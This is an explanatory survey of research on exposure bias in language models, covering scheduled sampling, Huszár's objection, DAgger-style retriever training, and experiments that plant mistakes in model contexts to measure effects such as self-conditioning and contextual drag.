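Ortega and colleagues call the problem open when the expert isn't available and the model has only recordings. If the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with that action may come from a round where the hidden fact was different.

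Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout each recording, and there must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, in which every combination of situation and action keeps recurring. Their practical method instead lets the learner explore the real environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still treats this kind of delusion as a known problem of learning from recordings.

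### When nothing is hidden

Self-delusion disappears when no relevant information is hidden from the model. If the paper's title page is in the prompt, for example, the model doesn't have to guess the author, and a name it writes adds no evidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings, because the observations reveal enough about the task.

The crate problem seems to be such a case, since the question contains everything needed to work out that 75 bottles remain. But a real model may be unable to do a calculation that the human writers could. The post on behavior cloning describes a person who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator. A model that copies this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, even though both have the same information. Similarly, a model that can't reliably multiply 6 by 14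 in effect lacks the product, and may treat the 74 it has written as the result of someone else's competent calculation.

Information can also be hidden from the student when the teacher is another model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been given the answer. With the answer available, the copy's output no longer shows hesitation, and the review warns that imitating it can harm a student that won't have the answer when deployed.

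A simpler argument, which doesn't involve hidden information, is that a model that never sees its own mistakes in training may learn to rely on whatever is in the prefix, including text it wrote itself. This is unproven speculation about what models learn, and it leaves out the mistakes and corrections in ordinary training text. Where the argument holds, training on examples of mistakes followed by corrections should help. Such examples would do less against self-delusion, because they don't show who wrote the paper.

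Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims as false when it was shown them separately, which fits both explanations. The model may have relied on its earlier text out of habit. Or it may have been unable to work out the answer before committing to one, and then treated that commitment as stronger evidence than the information it had about the claim itself. Douglas and colleagues tested their theory only on small games, so experiments that plant mistakes in large language models' text are needed to test whether these models build on their own guesses in this way.

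## Experiments on exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Researchers can measure whether a model predicts worse on its own text without inserting mistakes into that text. They let the model write freely, then compare its next-token predictions on what it wrote with its predictions on text by someone else. The main difficulty is determining the right predictions for the model's own text, since no reference text continues the sentences it wrote.

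### Excess error on self-written text

Arora and colleagues used a second model as an oracle, whose probabilities they treated as correct. At each position, they computed the KL divergence between the oracle's next-token distribution and the evaluated model's, with both models reading the same prefix. The average over prefixes from the oracle is ε, the error per token under the conditions of teacher forcing. The total over l tokens of text that the model wrote itself is R(l). If self-written prefixes did no harm, R(l) would equal lε, so the excess error is

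excess = (R(l) − lε) / (lε) × 100%.

For example, if ε is 0.5 bits per token, the baseline for 100 tokens is 50 bits. A total of 65 bits on the model's own text would then mean an excess error of 30%.

The evaluated model, the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019, 117 million parameters), continued 20,000 prompts, writing up to 512 tokens. The oracle was a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia articles. The excess error was 39% with sampling, which draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It was 61% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall. The decoding method doesn't affect ε, so these differences come from the prefixes.

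Arora and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate almost quadratically with length. The excess error did keep growing with length, but it was small compared with the theoretical maximum. For 512 tokens, the imitation-learning bounds run from lε to 512lε, and greedy decoding reached only 1.6lε.

Much of the excess seems to come from repetition. Given the start of an article about a naval blockade, GPT-2 with greedy decoding produced "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" again and again. The excess error fell to 25% when the temperature was set to 1.2, which flattens the model's probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more common. If the main problem were wrong words leading to more wrong words, this extra randomness should have increased the error. The problem looks more like an extreme form of prefix consistency, in which the model's best guess for the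 next sentence is a repeat of the previous one.

The measure depends on the oracle making accurate predictions on text it would never have generated. Wikipedia articles don't contain such loops, so they were unfamiliar to the oracle too. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found a related problem when much larger models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, taught a smaller student. As the texts got longer, the teacher's predictions on the student's text diverged further from its predictions on its own text.

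Excess error also isn't a measure of accuracy, since the model and the oracle can make the same mistake.

Excess error can also shrink without training on text the model wrote. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) trained small students to imitate a larger teacher on fixed texts and used the teacher as the oracle. Students that also matched predictions read out from the teacher's intermediate layers had lower excess error than students that matched only its final output. Fitting the teacher better can therefore make a student more robust on its own text, as the theory of behavior cloning suggests.

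### Recovery from a damaged prefix

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues found far less harm. They gave a model either a real prefix or one it had written, and compared the next 20 tokens. If exposure bias were serious, the text after a real prefix should be clearly better, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of a collection of Wikipedia articles and kept the other half for scoring. With prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, the scores for quality and diversity were at most about 1% better after a real prefix than after a model-generated one. The gap didn't widen with longer prefixes, except for one diversity score, where the ratio rose from 1.002 to 1.008.

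A second test measured the next-word predictions directly. He and colleagues trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from a 16-layer model and treated the 16-layer model's probabilities as correct. The small model's predictions were between 0% and 3% further from those probabilities on its own prefixes than on prefixes from the 16-layer model. They were about 88% further when the words in the 16-layer model's prefixes were shuffled, so the test can detect a bad prefix.

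When the model continued from a shuffled prefix, the shuffling harmed its output less as it wrote more. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), the published version of the study, suggests that this ability to recover counteracts exposure bias.

The effect was also small in human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5, raters gave the continuations an average of 3.61 for quality after real 60-token prefixes and 3.59 after prefixes the model had written. The averages for how well the continuation fit its context were 3.93 and 3.80. This larger gap may partly reflect the prefixes themselves, because the raters could see them and the model's were worse text.

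He et al. also give a reason to expect a small effect. Exposure bias would be large only if a model most often wrote the prefixes on which it predicts worst. Suppose half of all texts begin with A and half with B, but a model begins with A 90% of the time, and its prediction error is 0.4 after A and zero after B. Its average error is then 0.2 on real prefixes and 0.36 on its own, a ratio of 1.8. But a model that predicts badly after A has probably seen few texts that begin with A, so teacher forcing would also have taught it to begin with A less often.

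In these experiments, a model recovers if it returns to writing normal text, whether or not that text is true. A model that invents a date and then continues in good English counts as fully recovered.

Low exposure bias doesn't guarantee good text either. ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing, predicted better on its own prefixes than on real ones, but its developers acknowledge that it produced worse text than a model trained with teacher forcing. He et al. point out that a model that ignores the prefix and picks words by their overall frequency would have no exposure bias.

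### Why the two findings differ

Length probably explains much of the disagreement. He et al. used prefixes of up to about 100 tokens, while Arora et al. had GPT-2 generate up to 512. If the excess error grew linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% at 60.

He and colleagues also decoded differently. They drew tokens at random in all their tests, which avoided the repetition that raised the excess error under greedy decoding and beam search. Their distance measures also had an upper limit. KL divergence has none, so a few positions where GPT-2 gave almost no probability to a token that the oracle favored could add a lot to the total.

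Finally, the 4-layer model was trained on its oracle's text, but GPT-2 was not trained on the Wikipedia collection used to train its oracle. Part of GPT-2's excess error may therefore reflect differences in subject and style.

The two sets of results are compatible if a small model's own output makes its later predictions only slightly worse over a paragraph of randomly sampled text but does more damage over a page, especially when the program always picks the most likely words. The effect may also depend on the kind of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop in sound quality when an audio model works from its own tokens instead of the reference tokens. Some audio models predict several tokens for each moment of sound, so at least one is more likely to be wrong.

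### A market model with controls

Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, compared generated sequences with what actually happened, so they didn't need an oracle. Their model, with 78.5 million parameters, predicts the stream of orders and cancellations for Google's stock. They gave it 500 real messages from each of 4,096 stretches of trading, and it generated the next 500. At each position, they computed the KL divergence between the real and generated tokens across all stretches, and divided it by the entropy of the real tokens.

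This divergence was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. It didn't grow when the researchers compared real data with other real data.

Growth alone doesn't prove that the model predicts worse on its own text. A model with a small constant bias can drift further and further without its predictions getting worse, just as a clock that loses a minute a day is further off every day while running at the same speed. What slowed the growth is more informative.

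Bismuth and colleagues trained a second network, the critic, to tell real sequences from generated ones, and then adjusted the model so that the critic was more likely to classify its sequences as real. The divergence now grew by a factor of 2.3, and the total accumulated over the 500 messages fell by 26%. Spending the same amount of computation on ordinary next-token training didn't slow the growth. Making random changes to the model and keeping the best version didn't slow it either, and increased the accumulated divergence by 27%. The improvement therefore came from the critic's feedback on whole sequences, not from more training or lucky selection.

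The model's loss on reference prefixes rose by 0.1%, so a test that uses only reference text would have missed the improvement. Arora and colleagues argue that perplexity, the standard score for language models, has the same flaw because it also depends only on predictions from reference prefixes.

After 15 to 20 updates, the model began to exploit weaknesses in the critic, and by the fiftieth update one of three runs was 25% less realistic than the original model. The researchers therefore used a separate benchmark to choose earlier versions. Even in the chosen versions, errors in the gap between the best buying and selling prices were 34% larger, because the critic received only the messages and not the list of open orders they produce.

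Slower growth in divergence can also be misleading. With a different optimization method, divergence grew even more slowly, but it started 75% higher and ended almost at the original model's level.

### How scheduled sampling works

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in 2015 to let a model practice on its own mistakes during training. For each reference text, the training program does the following:

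1. The model predicts the next token from the current prefix.
2. The program scores that prediction against the next token of the reference text.
3. The program flips a weighted coin. With probability q, it adds the reference token to the prefix. Otherwise, it adds a token that it draws from the model's own prediction.
4. The model predicts the following token from this mixed prefix, and the program again scores it against the reference text.

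The program updates the model after each batch of texts and lowers q as training goes on. At first, q is close to 1, which is teacher forcing. Bengio and colleagues suggest three schedules for the i-th update, with constants k and c that set the pace:

- **Linear:** q = k − ci, down to a fixed minimum.
- **Exponential:** q = kⁱ, with k below 1.
- **Inverse sigmoid:** q = k/(k + e^(i/k)), with k at least 1.

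In the last schedule, q stays high for a while and then falls quickly. With k = 1,000, q is 87% after 5,000 updates, 48% after 7,000 and 4% after 10,000.

The models were small recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, so scheduled sampling took no longer than teacher forcing. Scheduled sampling is slower for a transformer, which can otherwise process all positions in one pass during training.

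On image captioning, the method raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. It also contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. On turning sentences into grammatical trees, it raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1.

Other variants suggest that matching training to use doesn't fully explain the benefit. A captioning model that always continued from its own tokens in training, as it would in use, scored only 11.2. Replacing reference tokens with random words from the whole vocabulary gave 29.2, so some of the gain came simply from disturbing the prefix. For the grammar task, which had only 40,000 training examples, Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method reduced exposure bias or just overfitting.

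### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that the optimum of scheduled sampling doesn't give the correct probabilities, even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent them.

A language with only two equally common texts, "Paris France" and "Rome Italy", shows why. A model trained on it with teacher forcing learns to write each city half the time and always follow it with the right country.

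Suppose the program now replaces half of the first words with samples from the model. Out of eight texts, four keep their first word, two with Paris and two with Rome. In the other four, the program draws a new city independently of the country that follows, which gives on average one text each of "Paris France", "Paris Italy", "Rome France" and "Rome Italy". Paris therefore appears four times, three times with France as the target and once with Italy. The best prediction after Paris is now 75% France and 25% Italy.

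The probability of France after Paris is q + (1 − q)/2. When the program replaces every first word, q is zero and the probability is 50%. The model then writes "Paris Italy" as often as "Paris France", because it has learned how common each country is as the second word but not how countries relate to cities.

Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward memorizing which words are common at each position and ignoring the words before them. Such a model recovers easily from mistakes because they no longer influence its predictions. It becomes less accurate and also less consistent with its prefix, whereas the worry about training a model on its own text is that it will stay consistent with its mistakes.

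This happens because the target no longer fits the prefix. Once Paris has replaced Rome, Italy is the wrong continuation, but it is still the target. The same problem occurs when the model writes a word too early. If the reference caption is "a large brown dog" and the model writes "dog" in place of "brown", the next target is still "dog", so the program trains the model to write "dog dog".

The objection matters less when the rest of the input determines the answer. In the crate problem, if the program replaces 84 with 74, the target after "74 − 9 =" is still 75. That is the correct number of bottles, which the model could learn to work out from the question. But it would also learn to write a false equation and to disregard its intermediate results, which are the point of working step by step.

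The same reasoning may help explain the captioning results, because the image remains available when the words in the prefix are wrong. Huszár instead suggests that Bengio and colleagues stopped training before the model reached the bad optimum and that the gain was partly a coincidence.

### Targets that fit the model's own mistakes

DAgger also trains the learner on situations it reaches itself, but an expert chooses a new target for each one. In the two-city language, an expert who saw that the model had written Paris would choose France as the target. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a task where the right target is always known.

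Their model is a retriever and doesn't write text. It searches for the passages needed to answer a question, one at a time. Each search query contains the question and all the passages found so far, so a wrong passage stays in the query for the remaining steps. In ordinary training, the query contains only correct passages.

On questions that required four passages, when the retriever worked on its own, 70% of its queries at the third step and 89% at the fourth already contained a wrong passage. The retriever found a missing correct passage 67% of the time when its query contained no wrong passages and 28% of the time when it contained at least one.

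Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce more mistakes. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from 1,358 queries and ran the same searches again. The success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the mistakes accounted for 11.3 percentage points of the gap, and most of the remaining gap came from the difficulty of the questions.

At the start of each round, the new method uses the current retriever to search for passages for every training question. For each query this produces, the target is the earliest correct passage that the retriever hasn't yet found. This target remains right even when the query contains wrong passages. If several correct passages are missing, the program doesn't penalize the retriever for choosing one of the others. Half of the training queries come from these searches, and the other half contain only correct passages.

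Qiu and colleagues then gave three versions of the model the same 3,403 queries, all from the retriever with ordinary training. The table shows how often each version found a missing correct passage at the next step.

| Wrong passages already in the query | Teacher forcing | Trained on mistakes collected once | Trained on mistakes collected anew each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
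| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Almost all the improvement was on queries that contained mistakes, as one would expect if the method reduces exposure bias. With the method, deleting the wrong passages raised the success rate by only 2.2 points, from 33.1% to 35.3%. Unlike the best model under scheduled sampling, the retriever didn't get worse when the prefix was correct.

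The share of questions for which the top five results contained every necessary passage rose from 44.6% to 50.5%. Inserting wrong passages without running the retriever gave 47.9%, and inserting the retriever's mistakes from a single early round gave 48.4%. So about half the gain came from including wrong passages of any kind, and most of the rest came from updating them to match the retriever's current mistakes. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

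*S²LMR* (2026) reports that training a retriever to search within long documents using its own noisy predictions worked slightly worse or no better than teacher forcing at the training length, and fell further behind as the documents got longer. The paper suggests that training against many similar passages from the same document had already made the retriever robust. If exposure bias is already small, noisy training prefixes can do more harm than good.

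### Scheduled sampling in current models

No leading language model is publicly known to train with scheduled sampling, although companies publish few details of their training. Some smaller projects still use it. *Predicting Through Generation* (2025) used it to adapt language models to prediction tasks and found that the result depended on how quickly training moved from reference tokens to the model's own outputs. On arithmetic word problems, a transition over 1,000 steps worked best. With 50 or 100 steps, the predictions became unstable, and with 7,000 the model remained too dependent on reference tokens.

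*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) applies the method to a small model that imitates a physics simulation. During training, the model's prediction replaces the latest set of measurements with a probability that rises to 50% over eight passes through the data. Huszár's objection is probably weaker here, because if a predicted temperature is slightly off, the true next temperature is still nearly the right target. Errors in words, such as Rome instead of Paris, can't be small in this way.

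Some larger language models do train on damaged text. LLaDA2.1 drafts a block of tokens and then edits it, and its training includes correcting errors. But *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the errors in that training are random substitutions, while in use the model has to correct its own plausible mistakes. The paper proposes training on the model's own errors instead.

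*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) drops the requirement to match the reference token by token. During pretraining, the model writes a whole continuation of a real text, and an existing teacher model judges its quality, using the original continuation for comparison. A good continuation can score well even if it differs from the original, whereas scheduled sampling would have treated it as a series of errors.

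## Experiments that plant mistakes in a finished model's context

Hard problems produce more mistakes, as in the retriever experiment, so counting mistakes in ordinary output can't show whether one mistake causes another. Researchers therefore put mistakes into the context of a finished model, whose weights no longer change, and compare what it writes next with what it writes after a correct version of the text.

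### One wrong number in a solution

The simplest such experiment closely resembles the crate problem. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took step-by-step solutions to math word problems that a model had solved correctly. They changed a number in each solution, cut off everything after that number and had the same model finish the solution. They counted the model as having recovered if its final answer was right.

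GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when the wrong number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. They also recovered more often when the researchers had garbled ten characters in the preceding text, as if typos were a sign of an unreliable writer. With GPT-4, Yee and colleagues also varied the evidence for the right number. GPT-4 recovered most often when the wrong number was a miscopy of one that appeared correctly earlier, and least often when the text had already used the wrong result of a calculation twice.

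*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers altered one step of a correct solution. The error led to a wrong answer in 28% of continuations. The model openly corrected the error in 27%, and in the other 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning it. In the crate problem, that would mean following 6 × 14 = 74 with the correct answer of 75 bottles. These shares depend on how the continuations are classified. A simpler, rule-based count found that the error led to a wrong answer in 43% of cases, which is still less than half.

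### A running total with a rewritten history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted many mistakes instead of one. They chose a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to the running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

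Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the smaller ones, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Writing 65 after 74 would therefore count as a success. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on, so the p in p^T isn't constant.

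Either the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the drop in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones, choosing what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies increased. They call this further drop self-conditioning, where a model makes more mistakes because its earlier mistakes are in the context.

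Larger models lost less accuracy as the context grew longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no mistakes. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted mistakes rose, so larger size didn't prevent self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning differs from prefix consistency. A model with perfect prefix consistency would carry a wrong total forward but do every later addition correctly, so it would score 100% under the definition above. The models in this experiment made new mistakes, as if they were continuing a careless bookkeeper's records.

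The researchers also looked for the effect outside their artificial task by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. These estimates are rough because whether an agent's step was a mistake is often a matter of opinion.

### Why thinking models stayed accurate

The result was different for thinking models, also called reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of planted mistakes, even when every earlier total was wrong.

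Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue text in the most likely way. The other is that the chat program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn independently. The table compares the three relevant cases.

| Model and setting | Trained to reason even when earlier reasoning is missing | Reasons before answering | Earlier reasoning in the context | Accuracy falls as planted mistakes increase |
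|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Gemma 3, told to reason step by step | No | Yes | Kept | Yes |
| Qwen3, thinking on | Yes | Yes | Deleted | No |

Each of the smaller Qwen3 models uses the same network with thinking on or off, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't protect a model from planted errors. The model also has to reason before it answers. Reasoning alone isn't enough either, since Google's Gemma 3 models still got worse when their histories contained step-by-step reasoning with planted errors.

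But the only stable case combines the special training with the deletion of earlier reasoning, so we can't tell from the data which of the two mattered. Separating their effects would take a thinking model that keeps its earlier reasoning, or an ordinary model that still reasons after its earlier reasoning is deleted. Sinha and colleagues tried the ordinary model, but it stopped reasoning once its earlier reasoning was deleted.

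Another test gives some indirect support to the deletion explanation. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it was given only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it was given, the better it did. But this test also removed the old totals, whereas the thinking models still had every wrong total in their context. Dropping old turns also works only because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns.

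Asking models to recheck their earlier totals was less effective. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

It is hard to see how accuracy could have stayed stable in the thinking result, unless the researchers scored this test differently. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier totals, which suggests that they added up the whole list again and reported the true sum. But by the stated definition, the true sum isn't a correct update of a wrong total.

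Reasoning also lets a model complete many more steps in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. If every step were equally likely to fail and the model never corrected itself, that accuracy would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Reasoning models did much worse when the planted mistake was a failed attempt at the problem they had to solve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition math problems, two sets of exam questions, a test of reasoning about code, and a number puzzle. For each task, the attempts came from the three open-weight models that did best on it. The researchers kept only problems for which those models had produced at least two right and two wrong solutions.

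The prompt contained one or two wrong drafts, with instructions to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it and then write a correct solution. Each model made 16 attempts at each problem. The table shows the share of correct answers for some contrasting cases.

| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AIME 2024 (math) | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
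| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 (math) | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 (math) | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 (math) | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 (math) | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 67.6% | 42.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 (number puzzle) | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

Cheng and colleagues call the harm contextual drag. It was small for GPT-5 and for Google's Gemini models, which they tested only on math, and large for most open-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The filtering left only ten AIME 2024 problems, so each one accounts for ten points of the score. But the drop was just as clear on the 653 Game of 24 puzzles.

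The prompt with a draft also includes an instruction to check the draft, and this extra work could explain part of the gap. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-OSS-120B's score on one set of math problems rose from 48.5% to 53.0%, still well below the 61.0% it scored without a draft.

To test whether the models were borrowing from the drafts, Cheng and colleagues used Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of parts that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one into the other. With the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, a wrong draft might be (7 + 8/8) × 4, which equals 32. Changing the plus to a minus gives (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24, so the distance between the two trees is 1.

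The models wrote solutions closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't. This remained true when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas from the draft. A solution close to the draft can be a successful repair, as the example shows, so closeness alone doesn't prove that copying did harm. But together with the loss of accuracy, it suggests that the models often kept the structure of a failed attempt.

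Labeling the draft as wrong didn't solve the problem. In one version, the prompt repeatedly stated that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% on AIME 2024, the same as without the warning. Qwen3-32B improved from 41.3% to 48.8%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0%. But on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Redux, five of six models did better with a labeled wrong draft than with no draft, probably because the label ruled out one option.

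Judging a draft to be incorrect didn't always protect a model from its influence either. In the attempts where GPT-OSS-20B judged the draft incorrect, it solved only 28.5% of the AIME 2024 problems. Nvidia's Nemotron-32B solved 93.3% in the same situation, more than the 83.8% it solved without a draft. These figures are somewhat inflated, because a model is probably more likely to spot the error in a draft when it can solve the problem.

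This can make repeated revision counterproductive. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it kept revising its latest solution, but rose when a majority vote was taken among its independent solutions.

Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch after rejecting a draft. With one wrong draft in the context, its score rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

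### Wrong answers repeated over several turns

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted wrong answers without any reasoning. In their conversations, the user asks the same question several times, and the history shows the model giving a wrong answer each time. The user then asks again, without having commented on any of the answers.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on graduate-level science questions with four options, and planted a randomly chosen wrong option in the context. If a model ignored the history, about a third of its wrong choices would match the planted one by chance. The actual share was between 45% and 87% after two planted answers, depending on the model, and between 75% and 99% after ten.

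The models also became more confident. Nam and colleagues asked each question 50 times and computed the entropy of the answers, which can be at most 2 bits for four options. After ten wrong answers were planted, the entropy fell from 1.16 to 0.48 bits for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.86 to zero for Gemma 2 9B, which then gave the same answer to a question every time. Planting correct answers also raised confidence, so a confident answer after such a history doesn't show that the model has checked it.

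Larger models also did worse when wrong answers were planted in their earlier turns. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% on 43 spatial reasoning problems. Answering a question well beforehand gave little protection, since a model's accuracy before the wrong answers were planted was only weakly correlated with its accuracy afterward.

### Why reasoning models coped with wrong totals but not with wrong drafts

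Both of the main experiments included Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. A long history of wrong totals did not affect these models, but a single wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 by 24 points. The explanation must therefore lie in the tasks and the planted text, which differ in four ways that could matter.

A draft contains a worked argument that the model can reuse and proposes an answer to the current question, while a wrong total is only a number that answers an earlier one. In the running-sum task, the model can ignore the old totals because the conversation still contains every word and its number, but in the draft experiment, the model is instructed to go through the draft. Adding small numbers is also easy for a thinking model, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models sometimes get wrong, so a model that rejects a draft may still be unable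 to find a better solution.

The instruction to check the draft can't be the whole explanation, since removing it only partly restored GPT-OSS-120B's score. Worked arguments don't seem to be necessary either. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering, and it still lost accuracy in the experiment by Nam and colleagues, where the planted text was only a wrong answer to the same question. (They did limit its reasoning to 2,048 tokens.)

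The most plausible remaining explanation is that a planted mistake does more harm when it points to a wrong answer to the current question, especially if the question is hard. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving a model wrong solutions to other AIME problems, or by proposing a wrong value for the next total before the model replies.

Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, so the drafts also show that this training doesn't make a model immune to mistakes in its context. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers often left small models vulnerable to such mistakes, but that adding planted mistakes to the training made most of them much more robust.

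### Deleting or rewriting an agent's mistakes

If mistakes in the context do harm, deleting them should help, as it did for Gemma 3 in the running-sum task. The evidence is less encouraging for agents, which call software tools and read the results.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied how six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) choose the next tool call after one has failed. Among four candidate calls, the models assigned the failing call a probability of 6% before it was attempted and 54% once the context contained the call and its error message.

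Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgment that didn't indicate success or failure. Most of the increase remained, and 83% of the effect came from having the call's wording in the context. These models seem to have copied text from their context even when the error message gave them a reason not to.

Deleting the failed call and trying again didn't raise the success rate, and it made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent. Deleting the call restores the context that led to the mistake, so a model that always picks the most probable token makes the same mistake again. In the running-sum task, each turn brings a new word, so deleting old turns doesn't recreate an earlier situation. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong worked better, removing 76% of the increase in the log-probability of repeating the call.

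Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the much stronger GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In their task, an agent fills in a plan, such as meals for each day of a week, by looking up the right entries with tools. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had made a wrong entry. They left that entry in the plan, edited only the agent's history and let one of the two models take over. The table shows how many of the next few entries each model got right.

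| Change to the history | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A note with no useful content | 51% |
| A truthful note that identifies the mistake and gives the right entry | 66% |
| The mistaken step rewritten as if the agent had made the right entry | 44% |

The right entry appears in the history after each of the last two changes, but only the note shows that the plan still needs fixing, which the rewritten history hides. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss was on entries that the rewritten step didn't mention. The note also had an unfair advantage because it supplied the answer for one entry, and most of its benefit was on that entry.

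Pakhomov and colleagues got a similar result on a second benchmark. When an action hadn't taken effect, the share of completed tasks was 45% if a message reported the failure and 28% if it falsely reported success. A mistake in the context can thus do harm if the model imitates it, but help if it shows the model what needs repair.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are among the newest models tested in these experiments, and the mistakes they were shown came from other models. None of the experiments tested the leading models of December 2026. GPT-5's small losses suggest that stronger models are less affected by wrong drafts, but its successors may have improved further or may still fail on harder problems.

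### Whether it matters who made the mistake

Much of the harm doesn't depend on the mistakes being the model's own. All the AIME 2024 drafts came from two Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B, so the 34 points GPT-OSS-20B lost on that test were due to other models' mistakes. Nam and colleagues found that random wrong options were enough to mislead the small models. For the three larger models, a wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 39%, about the same as the 37% drop caused by wrong answers in the model's own turns.

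Labeling a mistake as the model's own can still affect whether the model corrects it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) kept a false claim identical and changed only whether the conversation presented it as the model's own thought or as coming from elsewhere, such as the user. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it had an outside label, and the difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The models could evidently detect many of these errors but challenged them less often when they were presented as the model's own thoughts. This is the opposite of what would protect them from self-delusion, which comes from treating their own guesses as evidence.

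A model that flags an error more often doesn't necessarily recover from it, though. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the user's prompt included the drafts, which did harm even when the prompt labeled them incorrect.

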